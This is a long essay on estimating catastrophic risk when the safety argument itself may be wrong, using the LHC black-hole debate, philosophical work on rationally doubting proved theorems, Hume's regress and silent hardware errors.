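### Three layers of argument about black holes

Critics of the LHC feared it would create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. In 2003 a group at CERN, which runs the collider, answered that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody has observed. A year later a pioneer of the theory of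 black-hole evaporation questioned whether it happens. Johnson thinks this pattern could suggest that the researchers had decided on the answer beforehand. He quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, calling the reviews "a foregone conclusion".

CERN's new answer relied on *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Giddings and Mangano still regard evaporation as very well supported in that paper. Quantum mechanics implies that anything that can decay will decay unless a conserved quantity prevents it, and none would do so for a black hole made from ordinary particles. Such a black hole should last about 10^-27 seconds. But they also examine what would happen if it did not evaporate.

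Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce, so if stable black holes are possible, cosmic rays have been making them here all along. The Earth's survival doesn't by itself prove that the LHC is safe, because a black hole from a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one from the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Electric charge removes most of this worry. Black holes made from charged quarks would usually start out charged, and a charged black hole would lose enough energy inside the Earth to stop there, whatever its origin. Since the Earth is still here, charged black holes must be harmless. A dangerous one would have to be stable and yet able to shed its charge, and shedding charge depends on the same kind of quantum principles as evaporation. The two arguments therefore support each other, because if those principles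 were wrong, the case for evaporation would weaken but the case that black holes keep their charge would grow stronger.

Giddings and Mangano calculate how fast dangerous black holes could grow if they were stable and neutral after all. Black holes within the LHC's reach require extra dimensions of space, and their growth rate depends on the distance below which those dimensions would affect gravity. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole would need longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to seriously damage the Earth. If it is larger, the Earth might be destroyed sooner, but so would white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes made by cosmic rays. Astronomers see such stars that are a billion years old or more, which rules out any distance above about 15 ångströms. The distances that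 remain possible are therefore well below 200 ångströms, even though Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars. They conclude that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. They still do not accept the conclusion as final, because the physical theories could all be inadequate, the models of the stars could be wrong, or a long and difficult calculation could contain a mistake.

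### How small would the numbers have to be?

Ord and colleagues then work backwards from the stakes. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. Suppose society is willing to accept at most *l* expected deaths from running the collider. Then 6.5 × 10^9 × P(X) must be no more than *l*. Since P(X) is at least as large as the flaw term alone,

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10^-10 × *l*

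For illustration, Ord and colleagues set *l* at 1,000 deaths, so the product must stay below 1.5 × 10^-7. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that only one in 10,000 arguments of this apparent quality contains a serious error. The probability of disaster given an error must then be below 0.15%. They say that we have very little idea what this probability is, and that it would be "overly bold" to put it so low without a substantive argument.

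In their opening example, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used a probability of one in a thousand (0.1%) for a reader who thought a catastrophe "highly unlikely" even if the safety argument was flawed. That would satisfy the limit. But if the chance of a serious error is also one in a thousand, as their data on retractions suggest, the limit drops to 0.015% and that probability would exceed it. Giving any weight to future generations would lower the limit further. The inequality does not show that the LHC was too dangerous to run, only that the decision depended on the probability of a catastrophe if the argument was flawed, which nobody had tried to estimate.

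Events at CERN offered little support for an error rate as low as one in 10,000. Johnson recounts that one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test in 2007 because of a design error. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, said his colleagues were "dumbfounded" to have missed a very simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed it. Building a magnet is a different task from calculating how black holes grow, but the case shows that repeated expert review can miss a simple error.

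### What the press reported

Ord presented the argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, with Mangano in the audience. Ronald Bailey, reporting on the talk in Reason (*A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*), wrote that Ord had concluded the LHC should not be switched on. The paper makes the milder claim that the existing safety report should not be the final word, and that going ahead on that report alone would require further work on the missing probabilities and on the value of what was at stake. Sandberg was milder still in an October 2008 blog post, *It is hard not to write satire*, where he wrote that he and his co-authors were "emphatically not against the LHC or any high-energy research".

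Bailey's headline also misreported a probability. Ord had suggested a one in a thousand chance that the theories behind the safety case were flawed in some important detail, which contributes to P(not A), but the headline gave this as the chance that the world would end. Reason later printed a correction in which Ord estimated the overall chance of disaster at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Those figures are lower than the headline's, but they still correspond to between 6,500 and 650,000 expected deaths, well above the paper's illustrative limit.

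The LHC has since run for years without destroying the Earth. This is almost no evidence against Ord's estimate, because even at the pessimistic end he put the probability that the Earth would survive at 99.99%.

### Objections and replies

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error in a report that puts a risk at one in a billion will almost always raise the estimate. The true figure could be lower, perhaps one in a trillion, but there is hardly any room below one in a billion and a great deal above it, so almost any value of P(X|not A) will increase the estimate. If a report gave a probability very close to 1, allowing for error would lower the estimate for the same reason.

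Alexander gives a better explanation in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, where he extends the point from catastrophes to arguments of every kind. He separates the confidence an argument gives to its conclusion from the confidence a person should have after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong. If it is wrong, she falls back towards what she believed before she heard it. Suppose the figure in his election example came from someone who had hallucinated an angel's message instead of from a model. People would ignore it and return to even odds, rather than accept it on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

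This also explains why lotteries are an exception. If Bob holds one of a billion tickets, his chance is one in a billion, and doubts about how the lottery works do not raise it much. The organisers may have rigged the draw, but there is no special reason to think they rigged it for Bob. One in a billion was where the reasoning started, so an error in the reasoning does not lead anywhere else. (Alexander adds that the organisers might declare everybody a winner and split the prize. If the chance of that is more than one in a billion, it accounts for most of Bob's hopes.)

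One objection is that the argument would also forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world, and the stakes are just as high as with the LHC. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two expected losses cancel. But physicists had published papers proposing a mechanism by which the LHC could cause such a disaster.

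Mangano made a similar complaint at the conference, saying that he could apply the one-in-a-thousand estimate "to everything". Ord replied that it should apply only to experiments that threaten human survival, but when Bailey asked him to name another such experiment, he could not. Ord could have made a stronger reply by agreeing that nearly every argument has at least one chance in a thousand of being flawed, as Mangano rightly suggested, but pointing out that P(X|not A) varies enormously from case to case. For example, if the argument that pencils are safe were flawed, pencils would still be about as safe as before.

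Some physicists defended the collider with a version of Mangano's point. Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that the LHC had a minuscule probability of making dragons that might eat us, since quantum mechanics gives almost anything some chance of happening. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics were worried about a specific mechanism that the collider's novelty made relevant. He notes that a tobacco company could say just as truthfully that cigarettes have some quantum chance of turning into dynamite.

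*It is hard not to write satire* shows how the method applies to a far-fetched risk. Litigants had claimed that the helium in the LHC's cooling system might explode, and two physicists wrote a paper to refute them. Sandberg counted about seven independent arguments in it. If each had one chance in a thousand of failing, the probability of all seven failing would be 10^-21. His own figure needs the method's correction too, because the chance that the seven arguments share some hidden assumption is surely greater than 10^-21. Still, the risk is clearly negligible. Sandberg was more troubled by the endless number of barely possible disasters. He admitted that for global catastrophes, where even tiny probabilities matter, "we no longer have a rational way of telling what we can safely ignore".

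*The argument applies to itself.* Perhaps Ord and colleagues have made a mistake, and readers should take safety reports at face value after all. They accept this and calculate the effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that the report's 10^-9 is the right figure, and a 10% chance that their own 10^-6 is right. Then

0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^-7

This is still a hundred times the report's estimate. The arithmetic is correct, but it could be used to support any alarmingly high estimate. When we average estimates that differ by many powers of ten, the highest one largely determines the result unless we give it almost no weight. So the reply works only for a reader who already thinks the paper has a fair chance of being right. Most readers should think so, since its main formula is a law of probability and only the numbers are open to dispute.

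### Can anyone estimate the probability of disaster after a flaw?

Ord and colleagues call P(X|not A) the most difficult part of their formula. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests starting with the reader's prior. As with the imagined proof about e + π, an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can then reduce the probability of a disaster by a factor of at most about 100, however extreme its own figures. Alexander had seen online commenters put the chance of an LHC disaster at one in 10^25, because cosmic rays have produced so many similar collisions without harm. But that argument assumed that natural and collider collisions have the same effects, and Giddings and Mangano found the gap about speed in that assumption.

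Alexander's most extreme example comes from a creationist who calculated odds of 10^4,478,296 to 1 that God created the living cell. Alexander suspects that the calculation was correct. The number was the probability that a cell would assemble itself purely at random in one particular way, and the creationist had not allowed for the chance that this was the wrong thing to calculate.

Mangano spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40. According to Johnson, this was the probability that a certain white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes, not an estimate of the risk itself. The star's survival is extraordinarily strong evidence that the LHC can't make them if the model of the star is right, but it may prove nothing if the model is wrong.

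Falling back on the prior doesn't resolve the difficulty, because people also disagree about priors, such as the probability, before any safety analysis, that a new collider would destroy the Earth. Sandberg would give a higher starting probability to a scenario that is coherent and fits some physical theory not yet ruled out, so black holes rank far above killer tomatoes. This ranks the scenarios but doesn't give their probabilities. Past events can't supply them either, because the most severe catastrophes have never happened before, as the summary of Seth Baum's paper in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out.

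*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) examines how researchers produce such numbers. It groups the published collider estimates with simple extrapolations from past data, which it rates low for rigour and for handling uncertainty. Two groups used the same simple model to assess the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. At least one of those results must be badly wrong, though each may have looked reasonable alone. Beard and colleagues do not cite Ord's paper in their notes, but their finding supports it. They would like more structured questioning of experts, in which panel members give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. They also want researchers to report their confidence in an estimate separately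 from the estimate itself, as the UN's climate panel does.

Rowe and Beard (2018) argued in an earlier working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, that single figures are often unrealistic given the possibility of error, and that giving a range can be more honest. One of their examples is an estimate, made with 90% confidence, that the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001% and 7%. They warn that policymakers tend to reduce such a range to its midpoint, or to dismiss the risk because so little seems to be known. Like a single figure, a range also depends on the soundness of the argument that produced it.

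Recent work on artificial intelligence has run into the same problem. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that treating the possibilities evenly to deal with ignorance gives a higher probability of doom than one might first expect, because of how the layers are related. This rule is therefore not a neutral way to fill in P(X|not A). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concentrates on P(not A). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and a "defeater" is a specific reason why the argument might fail. The researchers had large language models act as an expert panel and estimate the probability of each defeater in a case about cyber misuse. The models rated all but one as highly likely, which the researchers put down partly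 to the case being unfinished. The estimates varied little between runs, but this shows only that the method is consistent, since models with a shared blind spot would agree just as closely.

A court or a government may only need to know whether P(X|not A) is below some limit, such as the 0.15% in the collider example, and a further argument can sometimes settle that. Giddings and Mangano's work on dense stars did this for the possibility that black holes do not evaporate. Where no such argument exists, Johnson proposes that judges consider whether the assessors' careers depend on the outcome and how many judgement calls their reasoning involved. This doesn't produce a number, but it uses evidence about P(not A) that the calculations leave out.

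Most of Ord and colleagues' practical advice also aims to lower P(not A). They recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that researchers look for different theories and models that lead to the same estimate, and that one team try to demonstrate the risk while another tries to assess it objectively. They believe such methods could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude, though they give no data for this.

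## Can it be rational to doubt a theorem one has correctly proved?

The usual laws of probability require credence 1 in every logical truth. Philosophers call obedience to these laws *coherence*. If the theorem is a logical truth, the proof checker's owner already violated them by giving it credence 0.5 before the run. But she knows that people and machines make mistakes, and it seems unreasonable for anyone who knows this to be completely certain of a long proof's conclusion. Either it can be rational for her to break the laws of probability, or rationality requires her to be certain of something she has good reason to doubt.

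### The proof and the chequebook

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, imagines that he has proved a fairly complex theorem of logic, T, and checked the proof several times. He is extremely confident of it. But he has made errors in balancing his chequebook, even after repeated checks, and he would not bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct.

Let M be the statement that a mistake in his thinking has led him to believe T although T is false. M can be true only if T is false, so his credence in M cannot exceed his credence that T is false. If he gives M a probability of one in a thousand, his credence in T can be at most 0.999. Coherence requires a credence of 1 in T, so any credence in M above zero makes him incoherent.

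Like the ceiling formula, M combines a mistake with a false conclusion, so it is narrower than "my proof contains a mistake". Christensen's argument therefore supports the modest claim that credence should stay below 1, but not the slogan.

The conflict with coherence also affects statements that have nothing to do with logic. Suppose Christensen has a credence of 0.99 in T and 0.3 in rain tomorrow. Since T cannot be false, "T is false or it will rain tomorrow" is logically equivalent to "it will rain tomorrow" and should get 0.3. But "T is false" and "it will rain tomorrow" cannot both be true, so the probability that one or the other is true should be the sum of their probabilities, 0.01 plus 0.3, which is 0.31. Any credence he gives the combined statement therefore breaks at least one law of probability.

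Someone might reply that a proof is the best possible reason to believe anything. If T is true then M is false, so Christensen's proof of T also proves that M is false, and he can dismiss M completely. Christensen answers with a story in which, after finishing the proof, he learns from a trusted colleague that his friend Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who take it prone to reasoning errors, and the other 1% are immune. The victims notice nothing wrong with their thinking, but most have unusually sweaty palms. Christensen's palms are sweaty too, which he had put down to excitement. It would be absurd for him to answer that the drug cannot have misled him because he has proved T. But the original reply would justify that answer just as well, so there must be something wrong with it.

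He may be one of the immune 1%, and his proof may be correct. Christensen grants that an immune person is better off than the others, who had already made an error before they heard about the drug. But they all have the same evidence that they may have reasoned badly, and Christensen thinks it would be irrational for any of them to ignore it. This is easiest to accept for a computer's owner, because the computer prints the same word whether its run was sound or faulty.

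He then extends the conclusion to much weaker doubts. Even a person who has never made a calculation error cannot be certain that such errors are impossible. The remaining doubt may be too slight to think about in practice, but it rules out a credence of exactly 1.

### A reasoner who never errs

Even an ideal reasoner, free of human weakness, can have such doubts. In this literature, an ideal reasoner draws every conclusion correctly from limited evidence. She knows all of logic but may not know how many stars there are in the Milky Way. Christensen points out that whether her own thinking is flawless is also a question of fact, and she would need evidence to answer it. A spotless record would not make her certain, because she might have made her first mistake a moment ago. A feeling of perfect clarity would not either, since some impairments do not change how thinking feels. The doubt extends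 even to "everything is identical to itself", because a drug or a demon might make a falsehood seem just as obvious.

If she could be unsure of her abilities in general and still be certain of T, and therefore certain that M is false, she could do the same for 10,000 theorems. Even if she began with only moderate confidence in her ability to recognise theorems, she could then count her results and conclude that she had been right 10,000 times in a row, which would take either extraordinary luck or extraordinary ability. She has no reason to believe she was that lucky. But she cannot use the count as evidence of her ability either, because that would be like testing a car's fuel gauge by assuming that its reading is the amount of fuel in the tank and noting that the two agree. Finding her theorems in a logic book would be evidence, because checking the book could have revealed a mistake.

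Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1987 that ideal intellects would be certain of their own coherence. His main reason was that such a mind would be fully integrated and self-possessed, but he also gave an argument about betting. Suppose a coherent reasoner thinks there is one chance in a million that she is incoherent. She should accept a bet that costs her $1 if she is coherent and pays her slightly more than $1 million if she is not. Since she is coherent, she will lose the dollar, and a bookmaker who knows only her credences can work this out in advance.

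Dutch book arguments usually show that a set of bets loses money in every possible situation, which is a sign that something is wrong with the credences behind it. Christensen replies that Sobel's bet loses only because the reasoner happens to be coherent, a contingent fact that the bookmaker knows and she does not. A householder whose house never burns down likewise loses money on fire insurance, but that doesn't show she should have been certain there would be no fire.

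### Logic, evidence and integration

Christensen concludes that three ideals of rationality conflict for any reasoner with limited information:

- logic: her credences obey the laws of probability;
- evidence: her beliefs about matters of fact, including her own reliability, fit her evidence;
- integration: her beliefs about a subject reflect how reliable she thinks her thinking about it is.

If a reasoner who has correctly proved T stays certain of it while reasonably doubting her own thinking, she violates the ideal of integration, because her confidence in T doesn't reflect those doubts. If she lowers her credence in T, she violates the ideal of logic, and if she dismisses the doubts, she fails to respect her evidence. Christensen compares this to Murphy's law, because if something may have gone wrong in her thinking about T, her beliefs fall short of at least one ideal.

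Christensen considers two ways to avoid the conflict between the three ideals. An omniscient being might satisfy all three, but would be no help in studying how to reason from incomplete information. A reasoner who never thought about her own beliefs would have no self-doubt, but she would be like someone who is certain it is four o'clock because it has never occurred to her that her watch might be wrong. Christensen prefers to keep all three ideals and accept that they limit each other, as simplicity and agreement with the data do when scientists choose a theory.

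According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, the laws of probability limit how much a reasoner who knows her own credences can doubt herself. She can give no more credence to being wrong about a statement than to its being false. If she is more than 99% confident of something, she cannot think it 5% likely that she is confidently wrong about it, because she would then have to think it at least 5% likely to be false. The article presents this as troubling. Doubting herself in this way would make a reasoner incoherent, so a coherent reasoner can never be in the state of mind that would give her a reason to lower her confidence.

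The owner of the proof checker avoids the difficulty by treating its verdict as a reading from an instrument that sometimes errs, and allowing for the errors before she forms an opinion. The doctor in one of the article's examples has a harder task, because she has already diagnosed an embolism when someone reminds her that she has not slept for 36 hours. But she can do much the same by treating her diagnosis as a tired doctor's opinion and asking how much weight such opinions deserve.

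### Defences of certainty

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that mistakes about the requirements of rationality are themselves failures of rationality. On this view, misleading evidence can make it rational to hold a false belief about the weather, but never a false belief about what rationality requires. Titelbaum restricts the thesis to truths that a person could know without observation. The argument starts from the claim that *akrasia*, holding an attitude while believing that one ought not to hold it, is irrational. If evidence could make it rational to believe that a required attitude was forbidden, a person with that evidence could escape akrasia only by giving up something that rationality required. It follows that when two equally well-informed people disagree about the same evidence, whoever judged it correctly at the start should not change their mind. By the same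 reasoning, the immune coffee drinker might be right to keep believing T.

Titelbaum also shows what we would lose by dropping the requirement of certainty in logic. A person should be at least as confident of a statement as of anything that implies it. It would be odd, for example, to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. In classical logic every statement implies every logical truth, so a person should be at least as confident of a logical truth as of anything else. If we allow someone to doubt that "all humans are mortal" implies "Socrates is mortal", we also have to allow her to be less sure that Socrates is mortal than that all humans are.

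These are good reasons for not giving up logic, but they do little to justify the immune coffee drinker's certainty. The thesis about rational requirements protects that certainty only if rationality already required it. Titelbaum leaves open whether such requirements cover only logical truths that are obvious or accessible enough to the person, and a theorem with a proof several million lines long is neither. Moreover, the coffee drinker's main worry is whether the drug affected his brain this morning, which is not a question about what rationality requires.

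Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, defends certainty more directly. He argues that someone can be perfectly rational while a demon deceives her about the world around her, but that the demon damages her rationality if it makes contradictions seem true to her. He concludes that ideal rationality requires getting logic right but not the facts about the world, because logical truths themselves justify certainty in them. On this view, everyone has justification for being certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved.

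People often cannot use the justification they have for a theorem. Someone who guesses that a theorem is true has a badly founded belief, because the same guesswork could easily have led him to a falsehood. Smithies thinks the drugged coffee has a similar effect. The drinker still has justification for T, but he can no longer be certain of T in a well-founded way, since he would reason just as confidently from a bad proof. An ideal reasoner avoids this problem because she responds perfectly to the logical facts. She can think "I probably reasoned badly, but T is certainly true" and satisfy all three of Christensen's ideals.

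Smithies agrees with most of what Christensen says about everyone else. By ideal standards we should bet the house against the nickel, but by ordinary standards, which allow for human limitations, we should refuse. By ordinary standards, a person should also hold the best-founded credence she can manage, which need not be the one closest to the truth. Suppose she has a list of 50 theorems and 50 logical falsehoods, all so complicated that she cannot tell which is which. She should give each a credence of 0.5, although the ideal credence is 1 for the theorems and 0 for the falsehoods.

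In *Christensen on ideal rationality*, Schwarz calls reasoning "a sign of cognitive imperfection" and suspects that the whole problem comes from picturing an ideal reasoner who works through proofs. A coherent agent is certain of T simply because she is coherent. She did not reach that certainty by any process, so evidence that her processes are unreliable is irrelevant to it. If she does go through a proof, she may be testing her own abilities against answers she already has, which is not circular.

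Schwarz's suggestion removes the conflict for ideal agents, but it also shows how little they resemble a brain or a computer. Every physical reasoner has to find out whether a long theorem is true, by a process that takes time and may go wrong. The owner can still borrow the idea of testing a reasoner against known answers, by running her checker on statements whose truth she has established in some other way. Its score is then evidence of its reliability.

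### Skipper against both sides

In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper argues that ideal rationality does not require certainty in logic. His example is Dr Smart, a brilliant logician who writes down a perfect proof and then learns that she was probably under the influence of a drug at the time. If she stayed fully confident, she would be treating the warning as misleading without independent reason to think it is. Skipper considers this dogmatic even if she never makes mistakes.

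Skipper argues against Smithies that a person who has justification for a belief should, at least in principle, be able to hold it in a justified way. A baseball fan with excellent evidence that the Red Sox will win may believe it out of wishful thinking, but nothing in his evidence prevents him from believing it for the right reasons. On Smithies's view, however, an ordinary logician who has been drugged has the strongest possible justification for T, and his own evidence prevents him from using it. Skipper admits that the principle may have exceptions, but thinks Smithies should explain why this case is one.

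Skipper's other objection to Smithies is that if Dr Smart thinks her proof is probably wrong and T is certainly true, she must think she was lucky to reach the truth. After a hundred such proofs, she would have to believe in an incredible run of luck. This is a serious objection to anyone whose certainty depends on the proofs. It has less force against the agent Schwarz describes, who doesn't need luck to explain why she was right because she was certain of all hundred theorems before she wrote anything down, but no physical reasoner can give that answer.

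Skipper also rejects Christensen's view that rational ideals conflict. On that view, Dr Smart can meet each of the three ideals separately, but not all of them together. If separate obligations add up to a joint one, as when someone who ought to buy coffee and ought to buy cake ought to buy both, then Dr Smart is required to do something logically impossible, which seems unfair. Christensen must therefore deny either that obligations add up in this way or that "ought" implies "can". Both principles are plausible, but Skipper grants that some philosophers have already questioned the first because of moral dilemmas, so he counts this as a cost of Christensen's view and not as a refutation.

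Skipper puts more weight on the complaint that the theory is incomplete. It implies that Dr Smart must violate some ideal but doesn't specify which one, even though the coffee story was supposed to show that she should lower her credence in T. Christensen could add that evidence and integration take priority over logic in such cases. Skipper thinks this would do little more than restate that rationality does not require certainty in logic. He tentatively suggests instead that logic restricts which steps of reasoning are acceptable, without ruling out any particular set of credences.

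Christensen, Smithies and Skipper agree that a fallible person who learns about the drug should become less confident of T, but they disagree about whether her lower credence falls short of some higher standard. According to Skipper, a minority that includes Titelbaum holds that evidence about one's own reasoning never changes what one should believe. Unless that minority is right, a reasoner that depends on hardware can rationally doubt a theorem it has correctly proved. The coffee story is a strong reason to think the minority is wrong, since a drinker who follows the minority's advice will be certain of his conclusion whether or not his proof is correct.

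### Can probability theory describe doubt about logic?

If rational people can doubt theorems, they need rules for doing so, and the standard rules for updating on evidence don't help. Under those rules, a reasoner who learns something new adopts the probability conditional on it. But a coherent reasoner gives the theorem T probability 1 conditional on any evidence, including the news about the coffee.

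To remedy this, Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* replaced what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. A person can then have a credence below 1 in a theorem until they learn that it is true. This describes someone who has not yet found a proof, but not someone who has found one and wonders whether it is right.

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber suggested another approach, which treats certain logical relations as if they were ordinary statements of fact that a reasoner could be unsure of and find evidence for. The worked model similarly treats the truth of the owner's theorem as if it were a question about the weather. All the laws of probability hold within the small set of statements that the model covers.

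Christensen objects that Garber's method still requires the reasoner to be certain of the simplest part of logic, the truths that depend only on words such as "and", "or" and "not". He also objects that a drug that distorts reasoning could distort reasoning about those truths. Titelbaum adds that the requirement can be weakened but never removed, because a theory with no fixed logic would place no restrictions on what a reasoner could infer.

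Christensen's other objection is that the method makes the quality of the reasoning irrelevant. He compares Cherry, who reaches a conclusion by flawless reasoning, with Kelly, who reaches it by her usual blunders. They think equally well of their own abilities and have equal reason to doubt themselves. If all that counts is that each seems to have a good argument, then both are equally rational, which seems wrong. The objection matters less for the owner of the proof checker, because she has never followed the proof and can respond to its quality only through the verdict "accepted".

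*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and others, describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and keeps revising these probabilities while a separate process lists theorems. Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The central requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm priced a theorem at 90 cents for ever, for example, a trader could repeatedly buy tickets and profit from them.

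This requirement implies that the probabilities converge over time and are coherent in the limit, though they need not be coherent at any finite time. When an efficient procedure can generate a series of theorems, the algorithm learns to assign them high probabilities, often long before each one is proved. For digits of π too far along to calculate in the time available, it settles on a probability of about one in ten for each possible digit, provided that no efficient method does better. A reasoner with limited time can therefore have good credences between 0 and 1 in statements that logic has already decided.

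All these results assume that the algorithm runs exactly as defined and that the process listing theorems never lists a falsehood. Nothing in the mathematics represents a flipped bit. If the program ran on the owner's machine and printed a credence of 0.999999999999999 in T, she would have to treat that number, like the word "accepted", as the output of hardware that may have failed. Her doubt about the hardware is additional to the uncertainty the algorithm describes, which is that of a reasoner who has not had enough time.

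### Hume's regress

If every computation deserves some doubt, so does the computation that estimates that doubt. David Hume thought this was enough to destroy belief altogether. In the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) on scepticism with regard to reason, he observes that the rules of mathematics are certain but that people make mistakes in applying them. Even an expert mathematician does not fully trust a new proof at first. His confidence grows each time he goes through it, and further when his friends approve. Hume concludes that all knowledge turns into probability.

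So far this is close to Christensen's argument. But Hume adds that a person who has estimated how often he errs must also allow for errors in that estimate, then for errors in this new allowance, and so on forever. He argues that each step reduces the remaining belief until none is left, because "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum". Hume thought human nature prevents people from giving up their beliefs on this account, but he found no mistake in the reasoning.

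A new doubt need not reduce belief. Suppose the owner thinks her machine accepts one in a thousand false statements, but then becomes unsure of this figure. She now thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 5 × 10^-4 or 1.5 × 10^-3. The probability that the machine will accept the next false statement is the average of the two, which is still 10^-3, because the true rate is as likely to be lower than she thought as higher, and by the same amount.

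More lopsided uncertainty does matter. If there is a 99% chance that the rate is 10^-3 and a 1% chance that the machine accepts half of all false statements, the average is about 6 × 10^-3. This is how Ord and colleagues' argument still raised the estimated risk after they allowed for being wrong themselves. But in that case the owner's original figure was too low, and she should have used 6 × 10^-3 from the beginning. Once she has averaged over everything she thinks possible, reminding herself that she is uncertain gives her no reason to lower her confidence again.

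Hume's other mistake is to keep only the first term of the kind of sum that Ord and colleagues used. He in effect multiplies the probability that T is true if his assessment of the proof is sound by the probability that the assessment is sound, then by the probability that his check of that assessment was sound, and so on. A product of endlessly many numbers such as 0.999 does shrink to zero, but the product leaves out the chance that T is true even though the assessment was unsound, as does the slogan about conclusions and computations.

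David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg work out what happens to endless chains of this kind in their book *Fading Foundations* (2017). Suppose that at every level a judgement has a probability of 0.999 if the next assessment up is sound and 0.9 if it is not. If the chain never ends, every level has the same probability *x*, so

*x* = 0.999*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*)

which gives *x* ≈ 0.9989. An infinite number of doubts has lowered the credence from 0.999 by about one part in 10,000. The title of the book refers to the way that distant levels lose their influence. In this example each step reduces the effect of whatever lies beyond it by a factor of about ten, so after ten steps even a complete change of mind at the far end would alter the result by less than one part in ten billion.

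Belief can survive even if every unsound assessment would make the judgement below it false, as long as the doubts shrink fast enough. If the doubt is one in a thousand at the first level, one in a million at the second, one in a billion at the third, and so on for ever, the product of 0.999, 0.999999, 0.999999999 and the remaining terms is about 0.998999. The total loss cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, which is just over one in a thousand. Hume's conclusion requires both that an unsound assessment always makes the judgement below it false and that the doubts do not shrink fast enough, and he gave no reason to expect both.

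### Estimating one's own error rate

The regress does not destroy belief, but a reasoner that estimates its own error rate has to use the hardware it is assessing. Suppose the owner's computer tests itself on millions of problems with known answers, finds no errors, and reports a false acceptance rate of 10^-9. A fault in the instruction that compares two numbers could make every answer seem to match, and the computer would then produce the same report, which is the same problem as in Christensen's fuel gauge example.

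Suppose a machine reports an error rate of 10^-9, but there is one chance in a million that the test behind this figure is broken. Suppose also that a machine with a broken test accepts one false statement in a hundred. This possibility adds 10^-6 × 10^-2, or 10^-8, to the average error rate, bringing it to about 1.1 × 10^-8, eleven times the reported rate. Running the same test for longer would not reduce the added 10^-8, because a broken test would keep reporting success.

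Using a different machine could reduce this kind of doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such doubts apply only to the reasoner they are about. A pilot who works out at 10,500 feet that she has enough fuel must consider that lack of oxygen may have impaired her judgement. Someone on the ground who does the same calculation from the same instrument readings has no such reason to doubt the answer. Likewise, the owner can have another computer score her machine's answers. The comparison fault would then go unnoticed only if the second computer had a matching fault or she misread its report.

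## How often does computing hardware give a wrong answer unnoticed?

The owner's figure of one silent error in a billion runs was an illustration. Several companies have published counts of silent errors in their data centres, which give a rough idea of the real rate. None of them was running proof checkers, so applying their counts to her machine takes some guesswork.

Engineers state failure rates in *FIT* ("failures in time"), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. A chip with 1,000 FIT of silent errors makes one every million hours on average, or about every 114 years. Its chance of an error is 10^-6 in an hour and about 1.7 × 10^-8 in a one-minute check. The owner's one in a billion corresponds to 60 FIT if her check takes a minute, but only 1 FIT if it takes an hour. These conversions assume that errors are spread evenly over time and over devices, which is badly wrong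 for silent errors because a few defective chips make most of them.

### What makes a chip err

Cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere produce showers of particles, and a single particle can release enough charge in a memory cell to turn a stored 0 into a 1. The cell works normally afterwards, so repeating the computation will almost certainly give the right answer.

Other faults persist or come and go. *LLM-PRISM*, a 2026 study of hardware faults in the training of large language models, lists hidden defects in the silicon, ageing circuits, and aggressive voltage and clock settings among the causes. These causes can combine, because a processor's signals have a fixed time to settle before each clock tick, and both low voltage and wear slow them down. A circuit with a slight manufacturing flaw may therefore pass its factory tests and begin to fail a year later. It may then fail only on inputs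 whose signals take the slowest path through the circuit, so that it multiplies most pairs of numbers correctly and a few wrongly.

### What error-correcting memory catches

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each word of data. The usual codes can correct any single wrong bit in a word and detect any two. If three or more bits are wrong, the code may miss the error or change a correct bit. Chipkill, a stronger family of codes, can correct up to four adjacent bits, which is enough to handle the failure of a whole memory chip that supplies four bits at a time.

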